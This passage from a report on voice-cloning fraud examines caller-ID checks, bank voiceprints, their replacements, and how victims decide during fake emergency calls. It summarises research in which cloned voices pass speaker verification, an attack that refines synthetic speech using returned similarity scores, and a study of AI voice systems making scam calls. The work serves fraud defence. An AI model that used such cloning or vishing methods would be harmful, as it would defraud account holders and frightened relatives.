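| Impostor claims to be the bank, from a rented number | Warning, if the customer looks | No check | No check |
| Impostor displays a relative's number | No check | No check | Automatic warning |
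| Impostor with a relative's cloned voice, from an unfamiliar number | No check | No check | No check |
| Relative calls from a stranger's phone | No check | No check | No check |
| Thief calls from a relative's own phone | No check | No check | Call passes |

The systems give the same result when a criminal with a clone of Emma's voice calls from a rented number as when Emma calls from a nurse's phone. No improvement to these systems would distinguish the two calls, because Emma's key is on a phone she does not have with her.

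Lynch and colleagues describe no visible mark for calls that pass the check. Without one, a grandmother who sees no warning cannot tell whether Emma's phone confirmed the call or was switched off. A criminal who spoofs Emma's number while she is on a flight might avoid the warning.

A thief with Emma's unlocked phone has her contact keys as well as her number. Likewise, someone who has taken over a bank customer's account can use the app to call the bank as that customer.

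Some criminals persuade victims to change their own phone settings. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reports that since December 2026 Android has blocked people from turning on its developer options during a call with an unknown contact. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, describes a warning for people whom a caller has persuaded to type a code that could forward their calls to the criminal.

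### Automatic warnings and warnings to look for

Daniel was protected because he remembered the call status while a persuasive man was talking to him. In 2023, when the status was in the app's settings, Monzo wrote that it should be easier to find during a call. Monzo now directs customers to the home screen. AuthentiCall was meant to require nothing of people except deciding whether to answer, on the grounds that ordinary users, and even experts, have trouble carrying out security procedures correctly.

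Ending the call automatically also gives the criminal no time to explain away the warning. Fake call detection is weaker in this respect because the grandmother has to act on the warning while a caller using Emma's voice tells her the phone has been acting up since the accident.

If the phone hangs up automatically by mistake, it cuts off a real bank employee, perhaps one trying to stop a fraud. Such mistakes should be much rarer than a voice detector's false alarms, because the phone checks a record of calls rather than judging a sound, but Google's announcements don't include an error rate.

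Another automatic warning appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number not in their contacts. It makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing, but it does not verify the caller. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes the warning's spread from a British pilot to most major UK banks and to trials in Brazil, India and the United States. Google says the British pilot helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them significant sums. It does not report how many people waited the 30 seconds and then paid.

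The other outcome figures also come from the providers. Monzo received about 700 fraud reports a month through its call status feature. Burner (2024), in the Google article *Battling Impersonation Scams*, calls the feature highly effective based on that number. But the reports come from customers who checked the call status, so they do not show how many others lost money without checking, or how many who reported a call would have hung up anyway.

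Banco do Brasil's figure is larger and easier to interpret. *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas* (Máximo, 2026) reports that the bank counted more than 77,000 blocked calls in the first week after Google began blocking calls to Android phones that displayed 4004-0001, a number the bank uses only to receive calls. That is about one blocked call for every thousand of its customers. Because the bank never calls from that number, every blocked call was spoofed. The count does not measure how much money the blocking saved, and the callers can switch to a number that the bank has not listed.

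## Bank voiceprints and the case for retiring them

Many banks, and some tax and benefit agencies, check callers' identities by comparing their voices with stored voiceprints, a technique called speaker verification. Voice cloning directly threatens this technique because cloning software is designed to reproduce the vocal features that speaker verification measures.

### How a voiceprint check works

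The customer first has to enrol. Britain's tax authority asks callers to say "my voice is my password" up to five times, according to HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*. Australia's benefits agency has them repeat "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. Other systems need no set phrase. Customers of Beyond Bank, also in Australia, talk to staff in their normal voice while the software makes the voiceprint.

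In current systems a neural network, F, turns the enrolment recording e into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the network on many speakers, until two recordings of one person give similar vectors and recordings of different people do not. The bank stores F(e). On a later call, the caller gives an account number and speaks, and the network turns this new recording, x, into a second vector. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, describe the usual comparison, which depends on the angle between the two vectors:

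s = F(x)·F(e) / (|F(x)| |F(e)|)

The similarity s is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The system accepts the caller if s reaches a threshold. As with a synthetic-speech detector, a higher threshold reduces false acceptances of impostors but increases false rejections of customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6199715* describes a Santander customer who passed the check in March 2025 and failed it in April, apparently because of crackling on the line. After she visited a branch, Santander removed voice recognition from her account and she could use telephone banking again. HMRC warns that laryngitis will also cause a failure. Every voiceprint system therefore needs another way to verify callers, usually security questions, which a criminal can also try.

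### Why a clone scores well

Developers usually measure false acceptances by comparing one person's ordinary speech with another person's voiceprint. A human mimic can copy the customer's accent and rhythm, but not the shape of the customer's mouth and throat. Cloning software doesn't have that limitation, because it generates speech to fit a numerical description of the customer's voice. SV2TTS, an early cloning system, took its description from a network trained for speaker verification. A synthetic-speech detector can use traces that the makers of a clone overlooked, but a voiceprint system measures the likeness they were trying to achieve, so better clones should tend to score higher.

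The journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account in 2023. He recorded five minutes of his speech, uploaded it to a free cloning service from ElevenLabs and, after some adjustments, got past the bank's voice check. He could then see his balances and a list of recent transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A criminal could use that list even without transferring any money, because a caller who can name a customer's recent purchases can convincingly pose as the bank's fraud department.

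BBC journalist Shari Vahl also got a cloned voice past a bank's check, as Devlin reported in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems* (2024). Such stories prove that the attack can work on a real telephone system, but they don't show how often it does, because journalists have less reason to write about failed attempts.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers in the laboratory, using three freely available programs and 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then measured how often ECAPA-TDNN, a common design for speaker verification, accepted the clones when its threshold was set for a false-acceptance rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

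| Cloning program | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |

A stricter threshold would not help much. RVC's clones scored 0.558 on average and fewer than half passed, while GPT-SoVITS's averaged 0.598 and more than half passed, so the threshold was probably between those figures. It would have to rise to about 0.68 to stop even half of the Bert-VITS2 clones. But according to Hong and colleagues, two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a threshold that high would also reject many real customers.

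Hong and colleagues write that clones can easily bypass "commercial" systems, but they tested a research model they had trained themselves, and a bank's product may do better. They also did not send the speech through a telephone line. Twenty minutes of speech is far more than a criminal could get by pretending to have dialed a wrong number, although podcast hosts have already published that much.

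Hwang and colleagues needed no recording of the victim. Their method sends generated speech to the verification system and uses the similarity scores it returns to improve the next attempt. It succeeded in up to 91.65% of cases within 50 tries. The result is alarming for services that reveal their scores, which Hwang and colleagues say happens more often than it should. A caller who hears only "accepted" or "not recognised" learns much less, and a bank can lock the account long before the fiftieth try.

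Some organisations' assurances to customers have not kept up with voice cloning. In February 2025, HMRC's notice still told taxpayers that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". In July 2026, HSBC's *Voice ID* page for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man still told customers that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". A criminal who has cloned a customer's voice does not need to steal the voiceprint, though HMRC may well be right that the stored voiceprint, which is in a proprietary format, would be useless to a thief. A customer can also hardly replace a cloned voice as they would a leaked password.

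### Altman's warning and the banks' replies

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and that accepting them was "a crazy thing to still be doing". Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025) also quotes the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, who replied that new ways of verifying people might be something to "think about partnering on".

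In 2023, Senator Sherrod Brown asked six large American banks how they used and protected voice recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US pols worried about voice cloning. Industry says they've got it covered*. In *Ban Financial Institutions From Relying Solely on Voice Authentication* (2024), ITIF asked regulators to prohibit financial institutions from authenticating customers by voice alone.

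"Fully defeated" slightly overstates the results. In Hong and colleagues' test, between 17% and 57% of the clones failed, depending on the program. But enough of them passed that voiceprints are hard to defend as a way to authenticate customers.

Banks mostly answer that voice is only one of their checks. After Cox's test, Lloyds described Voice ID as optional, safer than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods" and part of a "layered approach", as quoted in IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023). Halifax, in the same group, gave almost the same answer after the BBC's test, and Santander also called voice ID one layer of its security, according to NCFA Canada.

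In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, concedes that the industry has known "for a long time that voice ID is spoofable". He recommends combining voice with a PIN or a security question, and with software that checks for synthetic speech. The layers Benda lists for American banks include signals from the customer's device, extra confirmation for high-risk activity and human review.

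Some evidence supports Lloyds's comparison with security questions, at least for human impostors. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voiceprints with preventing £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, when 2.8 million customers were using them. Beyond Bank quotes a customer whose scammer "had everything from me" and still could not get in. Both banks were promoting their own services, and HSBC's figure comes from a time when good clones were much harder to make. Even so, a thief who has bought a stranger's date of birth and address still doesn't have the stranger's voice.

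The claim about layers is harder to check, and the instructions to customers do not always support it. In February 2025, HSBC's *Your voice is your password*, a page for American customers, promised "immediate access" to anyone who entered an account, card or Social Security number and said the phrase. Services Australia's callers enter a customer number and say their phrase, and don't need a PIN or security questions. An account number identifies the account, much as a username does, but is weak proof that the caller owns it. Santander's *Telephone Banking* does describe a second check, since the customer has to call from the number the bank has on file, but caller ID spoofing weakens that check.

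Banks may have further checks that callers never notice, such as limits on what a caller can do after a voice match. They have good reason to keep these secret. In a complaint about Halifax, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088* found it reasonable for the bank not to discuss its security systems with customers. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell how many checks a bank has. Cox's test doesn't settle this either, because he was calling about his own account, probably from his own phone, so a check on the device would have found nothing wrong.

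American Banker surveyed 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments in spring 2025. A third reported that their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, and another 47% were preparing for such attacks. A fifth had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes of every kind and did not measure how many institutions had changed or dropped their voiceprint systems.

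### Who has withdrawn voiceprints

Few organisations appear to have retired voiceprints. The clearest withdrawal came from Amazon, a supplier rather than a bank. In May 2025 it stopped accepting new customers for Connect Voice ID, a call-centre service launched in 2021, and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Cloning may not have been the reason. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, blamed Amazon's poor grasp of the technology. Pindrop, which Amazon recommends instead, also sells voice authentication.

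Meanwhile, Microsoft is adding voiceprints to its call-centre product, Dynamics 365 Contact Center. It scheduled a public preview for 31 August 2026, with one-time passwords as an optional extra, according to Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026).

Bank of Ireland announced that it would introduce voiceprints in May 2024, more than a year after Cox's test, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. In 2026, Lloyds Bank and Halifax were still inviting customers to enrol, according to each bank's *Voice ID*. Australia's tax office also still enrols callers, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026).

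The dates below are the latest for which each organisation's position is on record.

| Organisation | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Halifax | August 2026 | Offers voiceprints |
| Lloyds Bank | February 2026 | Offers voiceprints |
| HSBC, Channel Islands and Isle of Man | July 2026 | Offers voiceprints |
| HSBC, United States | February 2025 | Offered voiceprints |
| Santander, United Kingdom | August 2025 | Offered voiceprints for calls from a registered number |
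| Bank of Ireland | May 2024 | Announced their introduction |
| Beyond Bank, Australia | August 2026 | Offers voiceprints |
| HMRC, United Kingdom | October 2025 | Extending them to more helplines |
| ATO, Australia | January 2026 | Offers voiceprints |
| Services Australia | November 2026 | Offers voiceprints |

The older entries may be out of date. IT Brew's 2023 list of other banks with similar services, which named TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo, may be too. Banks can also drop voiceprints without announcing it, so more banks may have done so than the public record shows.

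HMRC has moved furthest in the opposite direction. About 1.5 million of its customers were using voice recognition by June 2025, according to ACCA's *Digital first services from HMRC*. It began enrolling callers to its income tax helplines that July and August, and scheduled child benefit for October and national insurance for November. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) gives better security, less fraud and shorter calls as the reasons. For callers who enrol, the voiceprint replaces the security questions rather than adding to them. The system works only for adults and in English, and some disabled people cannot use it, so HMRC has to keep the questions for everybody else.

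### What could replace them

The easiest replacement for voiceprints is a return to security questions. But criminals can find dates of birth, addresses and many other answers in stolen data or on social media, as TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers* points out. Honest customers also get the answers wrong. An older New Zealander who rang her bank in August 2025 to discuss her statements could not pass its four-question check. She lost access to online banking and said the experience made her feel like a scammer. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme sided with the bank in *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026). If a bank dropped voiceprints and changed nothing else, criminals could no longer use a cloned voice to match one, but fraud would become easier for those with stolen data.

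A one-time code is better because it tests for something that isn't for sale in a stolen database. The bank sends a short number to the customer's registered phone, and the caller reads it back. A criminal who has only a cloned voice and a date of birth fails this check. But he can ring the customer first, pose as the bank and ask for the code, as criminals routinely do in the bank-impersonation scams that Benda describes. A voiceprint wouldn't have stopped him either if he also had a clone of the customer's voice.

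With app approval, the bank sends a request to its app on the customer's phone, and the customer unlocks the phone and accepts, so there is no code to read out. Benda warns that criminals also talk people into approving logins, so the wording of the request matters. "Someone is on the phone to us and wants to access your account. Is it you?" is more useful to a frightened customer than "Approve login?" because it describes what is happening.

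Passkeys remove some opportunities for trickery. At each login, the customer unlocks their device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses a private key to sign a fresh random number from the bank. The device will sign only for the bank's real website or app, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Jeremy Grant, coordinator of the Better Identity Coalition, says in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* that public key cryptography is the one thing deepfakes can't spoof, "yet at least". Benda likewise asks policymakers to support phishing-resistant authentication, which includes passkeys.

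However, a passkey does not work over an ordinary telephone line, so the bank has to connect the call to a login, for example by having the customer sign in to the app and start the call there. A passkey also does not protect a customer who signs in and then follows a criminal's instructions, or who has installed software that lets the criminal control the device.

Lost phones are a further problem for both passkeys and app approval. A customer who has lost a phone needs a way to register a new one, and a criminal can call the bank, pose as the customer and make the same request. If the bank then falls back on a voiceprint or a few security questions, the account is only as safe as those checks. Requiring a branch visit or a waiting period would be safer, but less convenient for the customer.

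Some customers have no smartphone. Halifax's *Extra security when you shop or bank online* warns that people who don't use its app, or whose phone number it doesn't have, might not be able to continue. In New Zealand, a man complained on his wife's behalf that her bank discriminated against older customers by requiring approval through an app. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) found that the change applied to customers of all ages and was part of an industry-wide shift. This finding answers the legal complaint but does little to help people who cannot run the app.

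These customers are probably among the most likely to bank by telephone, so a plan to retire voiceprints has to include them. Halifax's online security options include a phone call from the bank, which can work with a landline. Lloyds accepts a security number or password when Voice ID fails. A persuasive caller can still trick someone into revealing either one, but cloning the customer's voice does not reveal them. Banks could also issue small code-generating devices to customers who want one.

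### Voice as proof and voice as a warning

Adding a voiceprint to another check can make an account safer or less safe, depending on whether callers must pass both checks or can choose between them. Suppose that 56% of clones pass the voiceprint, as GPT-SoVITS's did, and that a criminal has a 30% chance of answering the security questions. If the two chances are independent and he may try both routes, he gets in 69% of the time:

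1 − (0.44 × 0.70) ≈ 0.69

If he has to pass both, his chance falls to 17%:

0.56 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17

Requiring both the voiceprint and the questions turns away more genuine customers than accepting either one. If 95% of them pass the voiceprint and 90% can answer the questions, nearly all get through when either is enough, but about 14 in 100 fail when the bank requires both. It is easy to see why an organisation that wants shorter calls would let the voiceprint replace the questions.

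A bank can also keep the voiceprint without letting a match grant access. With the same 95% pass rate for genuine customers and Hong and colleagues' rates for impostors, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is the customer rather than a human impostor by 9,500 (0.95/0.0001). Against an impostor with a clone, it multiplies them by only 1.7 (0.95/0.56), which is close to worthless. A mismatch is informative in both cases, multiplying the odds of a human impostor by about 20 and of a clone by about 9. These numbers would differ on a real telephone line, but a mismatch should still be better evidence of a clone than a match is against one, wherever clones pass often and customers seldom fail.

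So a bank could reasonably ask more questions after a mismatch while giving no weight to a match. Voiceprints are also useful in investigations. The ATO sometimes creates them to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. A voiceprint of a known fraudster can help identify him if he calls about another account in his own voice, but not if he uses a clone.

ITIF's proposed ban would still allow all these uses, because it applies only to banks that rely "solely" on voice. Regulators would need to define "solely" carefully. If they counted the account number as a second proof, a bank could keep admitting anyone who typed the number and played a good enough clone. A useful rule would require at least one proof that a criminal cannot get from a recording of the customer or from stolen personal data, and would apply the same requirement to the fallback for callers who fail the usual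 check.

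## How people decide during a fraudulent emergency call

In a relative-in-distress call, a family member seems to be hurt, arrested or kidnapped. Unlike a bank clerk checking a customer, the person who answers believes that waiting could be fatal. Researchers cannot ethically stage such a call, so the evidence on how people decide comes from victims' accounts, surveys about other frauds, and experiments with imagined calls or milder emotions.

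### Five and a half hours on the line

In *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony to the US Senate, Deborah Del Mastro describes how the supposed kidnapper kept her on the telephone for five and a half hours. He rang at 10:22 in the morning and asked whether her daughter, Sarah, had panic attacks. Then he played the crying voice. His question prepared Del Mastro to hear panic, which would also have excused anything odd about the sound. (Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) treats the use of AI as suspected, not proved.)

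The man wanted $20,000 and threatened to sell Sarah if he didn't get it. Del Mastro dressed, mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband and left the house with the man still on the line. He had told her to keep the phone charged and said she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch.

She sent $2,000 from a Walmart and texted him a photo of the receipt. He claimed the transfer had gone wrong, then demanded $500 she had in another account. By then she had locked her keys in her car and had to call her husband for a lift, so the man started extorting him too. She sent the $500 from a Walgreens, and her husband sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, the daughter's voice came on again to say she was sorry and loved her mother. A second, harsher man then took over the threats. The criminals asked for another $2,000 and settled for the $1,200 the couple had left.

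Nearly every instruction made it harder to find out that Sarah was at work. The deadlines left little time to question the story, and driving between shops in two towns used up much of that time. Sending Del Mastro out of the house separated her from her husband just when he might have started asking questions. In the shop she had to stay silent and leave the phone on so that the man could hear everything. A cashier who might have recognised the fraud therefore saw only a quiet customer sending money to Mexico.

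The open line probably did the most damage, because it let the man listen for any attempt to get help and kept her own telephone busy. His threat also made her think that hanging up, the obvious way to check, might get her daughter killed.

Her husband's presence did not protect them from the fraud. He learned of the kidnapping from a few mouthed words, and when he joined her, the man was listening to them both.

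### Paying without being sure

A parent does not have to be certain that such a story is true before paying makes sense. Let p be the probability she gives it, L the most she would give up to save her child, and C the sum the caller demands. Paying looks worthwhile when

pL > C

If a mother would give up $1 million to save her daughter and the caller wants $5,400, she should pay as long as she thinks the chance of a real kidnapping is above 0.54%. The $1 million is an invented figure, and most parents would refuse to name a limit, which lowers the threshold further. A vague suspicion therefore does not protect her. She needs evidence that brings that chance close to zero, such as her daughter's voice on her daughter's own phone, and she has to believe it is safe to get it.

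The formula assumes a calm person. Psychologists use the term visceral factors for states of strong arousal such as fear, anger and excitement. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) summarises the theory that these states help a swindler by pushing people towards quick rules of thumb and fixing their attention on what the swindler offers, away from signs of deception. In a kidnapping call, the swindler offers the daughter's safe return.

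Much of this literature is theoretical, so Kircanski and colleagues ran an experiment. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 to play a computer game in which they won or lost small sums by pressing a key quickly. The researchers rigged the game so that some players lost a few dollars and then gradually won, to the sound of applause or a cash register, while others won first and then gradually lost, to booing or a buzzer. A calm group played in silence for almost nothing. After each of eight rounds, players saw an advertisement that the FTC had judged misleading, and rated how much they believed it and how likely they were to buy the product.

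Both the excited and the angry players were more willing to buy than the calm ones, but they found the advertisements no more believable than the calm players did. If the same thing happens on the telephone, a frightened parent may pay without finding the caller's story any more convincing, and a warning that only makes the story less believable may not stop her.

This evidence has limits. The main analysis covers only participants whose emotions changed as intended, a little over half of those in the two emotional groups, and the effect was weaker among the rest. Participants also didn't actually buy anything. Fear may affect decisions differently from anger. Kircanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which anger led people to take more risks and fear led them to take fewer. But in a kidnapping call, paying seems to be the cautious choice, so an aversion to risk could help the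 criminal.

### How 4,100 people judged fraud calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI fraud calls. The researchers recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller on five-point scales, and, if the call was fraudulent, said whether they would do what the caller asked. Each speaker was either a human or one of six AI voice systems. The five fraudulent stories were about a Mastercard account, a Gmail account, a donation, a grandmother and the police, and a sister in distress. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length.

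Across all five stories, 16.5% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure". The share was highest, at 36.1%, for the story about a sister in distress, whose voice was cloned with ElevenLabs. The odds of either answer were 5.3 times as high for the sister story as for the Mastercard story, which implies that roughly 10% of participants gave one of those answers to the Mastercard story. The odds for the donation and grandmother stories were about three times those for Mastercard, and the Gmail story was no more effective than Mastercard.

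The caller's story seems to matter at least as much as the technology. When a human asked for a donation, 32.6% of listeners answered "yes" or "unsure", almost as many as for the cloned voice of a sister. Participants also rated callers lower in fraudulent calls than in innocuous ones, whether they heard the call or read it, so much of their suspicion must have come from the words.

Participants rated how persuasive, trustworthy, friendly and human the caller sounded. Persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether participants thought the caller was a person or a machine. This finding is less informative than it looks, because the same person rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, and someone who has just decided to help will naturally call the caller persuasive.

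Participants were also poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They identified 70.3% of the AI voices but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the condition. They seem to have suspected most callers of being AI, a stronger version of the distrust that Müller and Choong found in their listening game. Frequent users of AI did no better than people who never used it.

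The 36% measures stated intentions about a recording and includes people who were unsure, so it does not estimate how many parents would pay. Nobody risked any money, and the voice did not belong to any participant's sister. A real call could persuade more people because the listener is frightened and knows the voice. It could also persuade fewer, since wiring money takes far more effort than ticking "yes" and some people would try to ring their sister before they reached a shop. The ranking of the stories is more reliable than the percentages, but the sister and Mastercard calls differed in both voice and story, so comparing them does not show how much the cloned voice added.

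Heiding and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI callers is their low cost, not superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a fraudster paying American wages would lose $27 an hour, while several of the AI systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building such a system would cost about $16,000 in labour, and the profitable ones would need 226 to 655 days of nonstop calling to earn that back. These profits are small, and real fraud gangs rarely pay American wages. But a criminal whose calls cost almost nothing can make money even if very few people comply, so a defence that protects most people may still leave the calls profitable.

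### Who lost money and who walked away

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau (BBB). The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, a BBB institute and the Stanford Center on Longevity jointly conducted the study. Of the participants, 47% had ignored the approach, 30% had engaged with the fraudster but paid nothing, and 23% had lost money.

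Among those who engaged, people who lost money agreed more strongly that they had been under time pressure, that they had felt intimidated and that the fraudster had seemed official. They were also more likely to have had nobody to discuss the matter with, or to have chosen not to. They reported slightly more loneliness, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 3 to 9, compared with 4.0 for people who lost nothing.

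These comparisons fit what Del Mastro's caller did, but people answered the survey after they knew the outcome. Someone who lost $600, the median loss in the survey, has a reason to remember being rushed. The sample also consists of people who report scams, and few of them can have had a call like Del Mastro's, since the most common reports concerned technical support, tax, phishing and online purchases.

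In this sample, 11% of people whom a fraudster telephoned lost money, compared with 53% of those who encountered the scam on social media. For false tax demands, only 3% lost money even though the callers typically threaten arrest, so a threat alone does not seem to be enough to make most people pay. People may have already heard of the tax scam, or thought it unlikely that they owed anything. A parent has no such reason to dismiss a voice that sounds like her daughter's.

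Among people who engaged with a fraudster but escaped, the most common reason, given by 71%, was that something had not felt right. Only 26% had looked into the offer, and 16% had checked the fraudster's background. However, a call about a relative in distress is meant to alarm the listener, who can easily mistake a sense that something is off for worry about the relative.

A fifth of those who engaged said a company or agency had tried to stop the scam, and 51% of that fifth lost nothing. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but about 57% of everyone who engaged lost nothing, so the 51% figure alone does not show that intervention works. The comparison probably understates the effect of cashiers and bank tellers, because they tend to meet people who are already about to pay.

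Stressful events in a person's life may also matter. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A MOMENT'S NOTICE*, surveyed 3,280 people for AARP, an American organisation for older people. Those who had lost money reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, against 1.9 for the others, and stronger emotions. They had also encountered 58% more frauds, so greater exposure may partly explain why they lost money.

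### Remembering under stress

Some defences require a frightened person to remember a word, a number or that a banking app has a certain feature, and acute stress can interfere with this. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval* (Klier and Buratto, 2020) reviewed 13 studies with 962 participants, most of whom had learned words or pictures a day before the test. Researchers then put some participants under stress by having them either hold a hand in ice water or give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud in front of strangers.

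In 16 of the 25 experiments in these studies, stressed people remembered less well, though sometimes only if their stress hormones had risen. In two they remembered better, and in seven stress had no effect. The timing of the test explains some of the difference. Stressed and unstressed people usually remembered about equally well when tested immediately after the stress began, but stressed people did either the same or worse when tested 10 to 45 minutes later. The usual explanation is that the body releases adrenaline, which raises alertness, within seconds, but releases cortisol, which hampers recall, over several minutes.

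A parent may therefore remember a plan better in the first minute of a call than after half an hour of threats. This is an extrapolation, because a list of thirty nouns is much easier to forget than one family arrangement, and holding a hand in ice water is a different kind of stress from hearing that a relative has been kidnapped. Practising the plan might also help. In one of the studies, people who had practised recalling the material remembered it as well after stress as people who had not been stressed, while those who had not practised did worse. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a later review, also links acute stress, including time pressure, to less accurate recall.

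Memory experiments don't test whether people remember without a prompt, because the experimenter asks participants to recall the words. On a fraudulent call, nobody asks the victim whether she has a plan, so she has to think of it herself while a man shouts at her to get dressed.

### Are older people more gullible?

Del Mastro testified at a hearing on "the New Frontier of Senior Fraud" (Senate Aging Committee, *The AI Deception Machine*, 2026). The evidence is surprisingly weak for the common assumption that older people fall for fraud because they are more trusting or less sharp.

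Arshad reports that Gallup found no difference between age groups in how often people fell victim to scams. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who lost money were on average two to three years younger than those who had ignored the approach. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) finds no consensus in the research, and *Spot the Scam* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled whether older people are more susceptible or just report more fraud. Young people fall for it too. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* compared individuals in a sample of mostly female university students. Those who had lost money scored higher on gullibility, but they answered after the fraud, which may have changed how they saw themselves.

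Kircanski and colleagues' older participants were more willing than younger ones to buy the misleadingly advertised products, whatever their mood. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores or reaction times. The effect of arousal did not differ significantly between the two age groups. *Scammers Play On Older Adults' Emotions, Study Finds* (2017), an early report of the same research, said that emotion had made a difference only among the older participants. Both statements can come from the same data, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other without differing significantly between them.

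*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* describes an experiment with emotional pleas, which more closely resemble a distress call. Some of the pleas came from people who turned out to be murderers. Older adults were more inclined than young adults to believe the pleas, and participants who believed more gave the murderers more money. Yet both age groups gave similar amounts overall, about $31, so something else must have offset the older group's greater trust.

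Differences among older people may matter more than age. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* links victimisation in normally ageing adults to lower cognitive ability and certain personality traits, but not to demographic characteristics or how trusting they were. The two studies in Klier and Buratto's review that included people aged 56 to 76 found no memory impairment under stress in that group, and their cortisol rose less than that of younger participants.

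Older people still need protection. Kircanski and colleagues point out that they often live on fixed incomes and have less time to make up a loss. Scammers also write some scripts for them, such as the call from a grandchild in jail. But a defence designed only for confused old people would miss most of the people these calls can frighten, including middle-aged parents.

### What warnings and training change

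In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 9% of people who had already heard of a particular scam lost money to it, compared with 34% of those who had not. Knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because a scam that everybody has heard of, such as the false tax demand, may also be easy to resist. Still, people can hardly watch for a fraud they have never heard of. Nearly 46% of British adults did not know that voice-cloning scams existed, according to a Starling Bank survey quoted in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*.

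In the Abertay research, warning listeners about the risk of fraud had little effect unless the warning also explained what AI voices can now do. Even then, listeners became more cautious but no more accurate. This caution does little harm when the caller claims to be a courier company, but a parent who doubts every voice will also doubt a daughter who has really crashed her car.

Warnings before a call do not reliably stop people from cooperating during it. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 240 people talked to an AI system that tried to extract information from them. Many gave it some, even after an explicit warning about such calls. About 63% described their first impression of the caller as positive.

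A warning during the call might work better. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played 98 people a simulated five-stage call from a fake prosecutor. One group got no help. Another got a single AI warning in the fourth stage, when the caller asked for financial information. For a third group, an AI system predicted at every stage what the caller would say next. The table gives the average suspicion ratings.

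| Stage of the call | Prediction at every stage | Single warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake case introduced | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| Listener's alleged involvement | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| "Recorded investigation" set up | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Financial information requested | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Summons announced | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated predictions raised suspicion more than a single warning did. The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages, where suspicion was just 0.27 and 0.10 points higher with repeated predictions than with a single warning. One well-timed warning therefore seems to have produced most of the increase. Suspicion fell in all three groups midway through the call, while the caller was setting up an official-sounding procedure, so a listener who starts out doubtful may not stay that way.

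The researchers had told participants beforehand that the caller might be a swindler, so suspicion began high. They measured how suspicious people felt, not whether they hung up. A real caller would also respond to a warning. Kim and colleagues note that swindlers can counter one by producing forged court documents, and Del Mastro's caller could have said that an alert on her phone was putting Sarah in danger.

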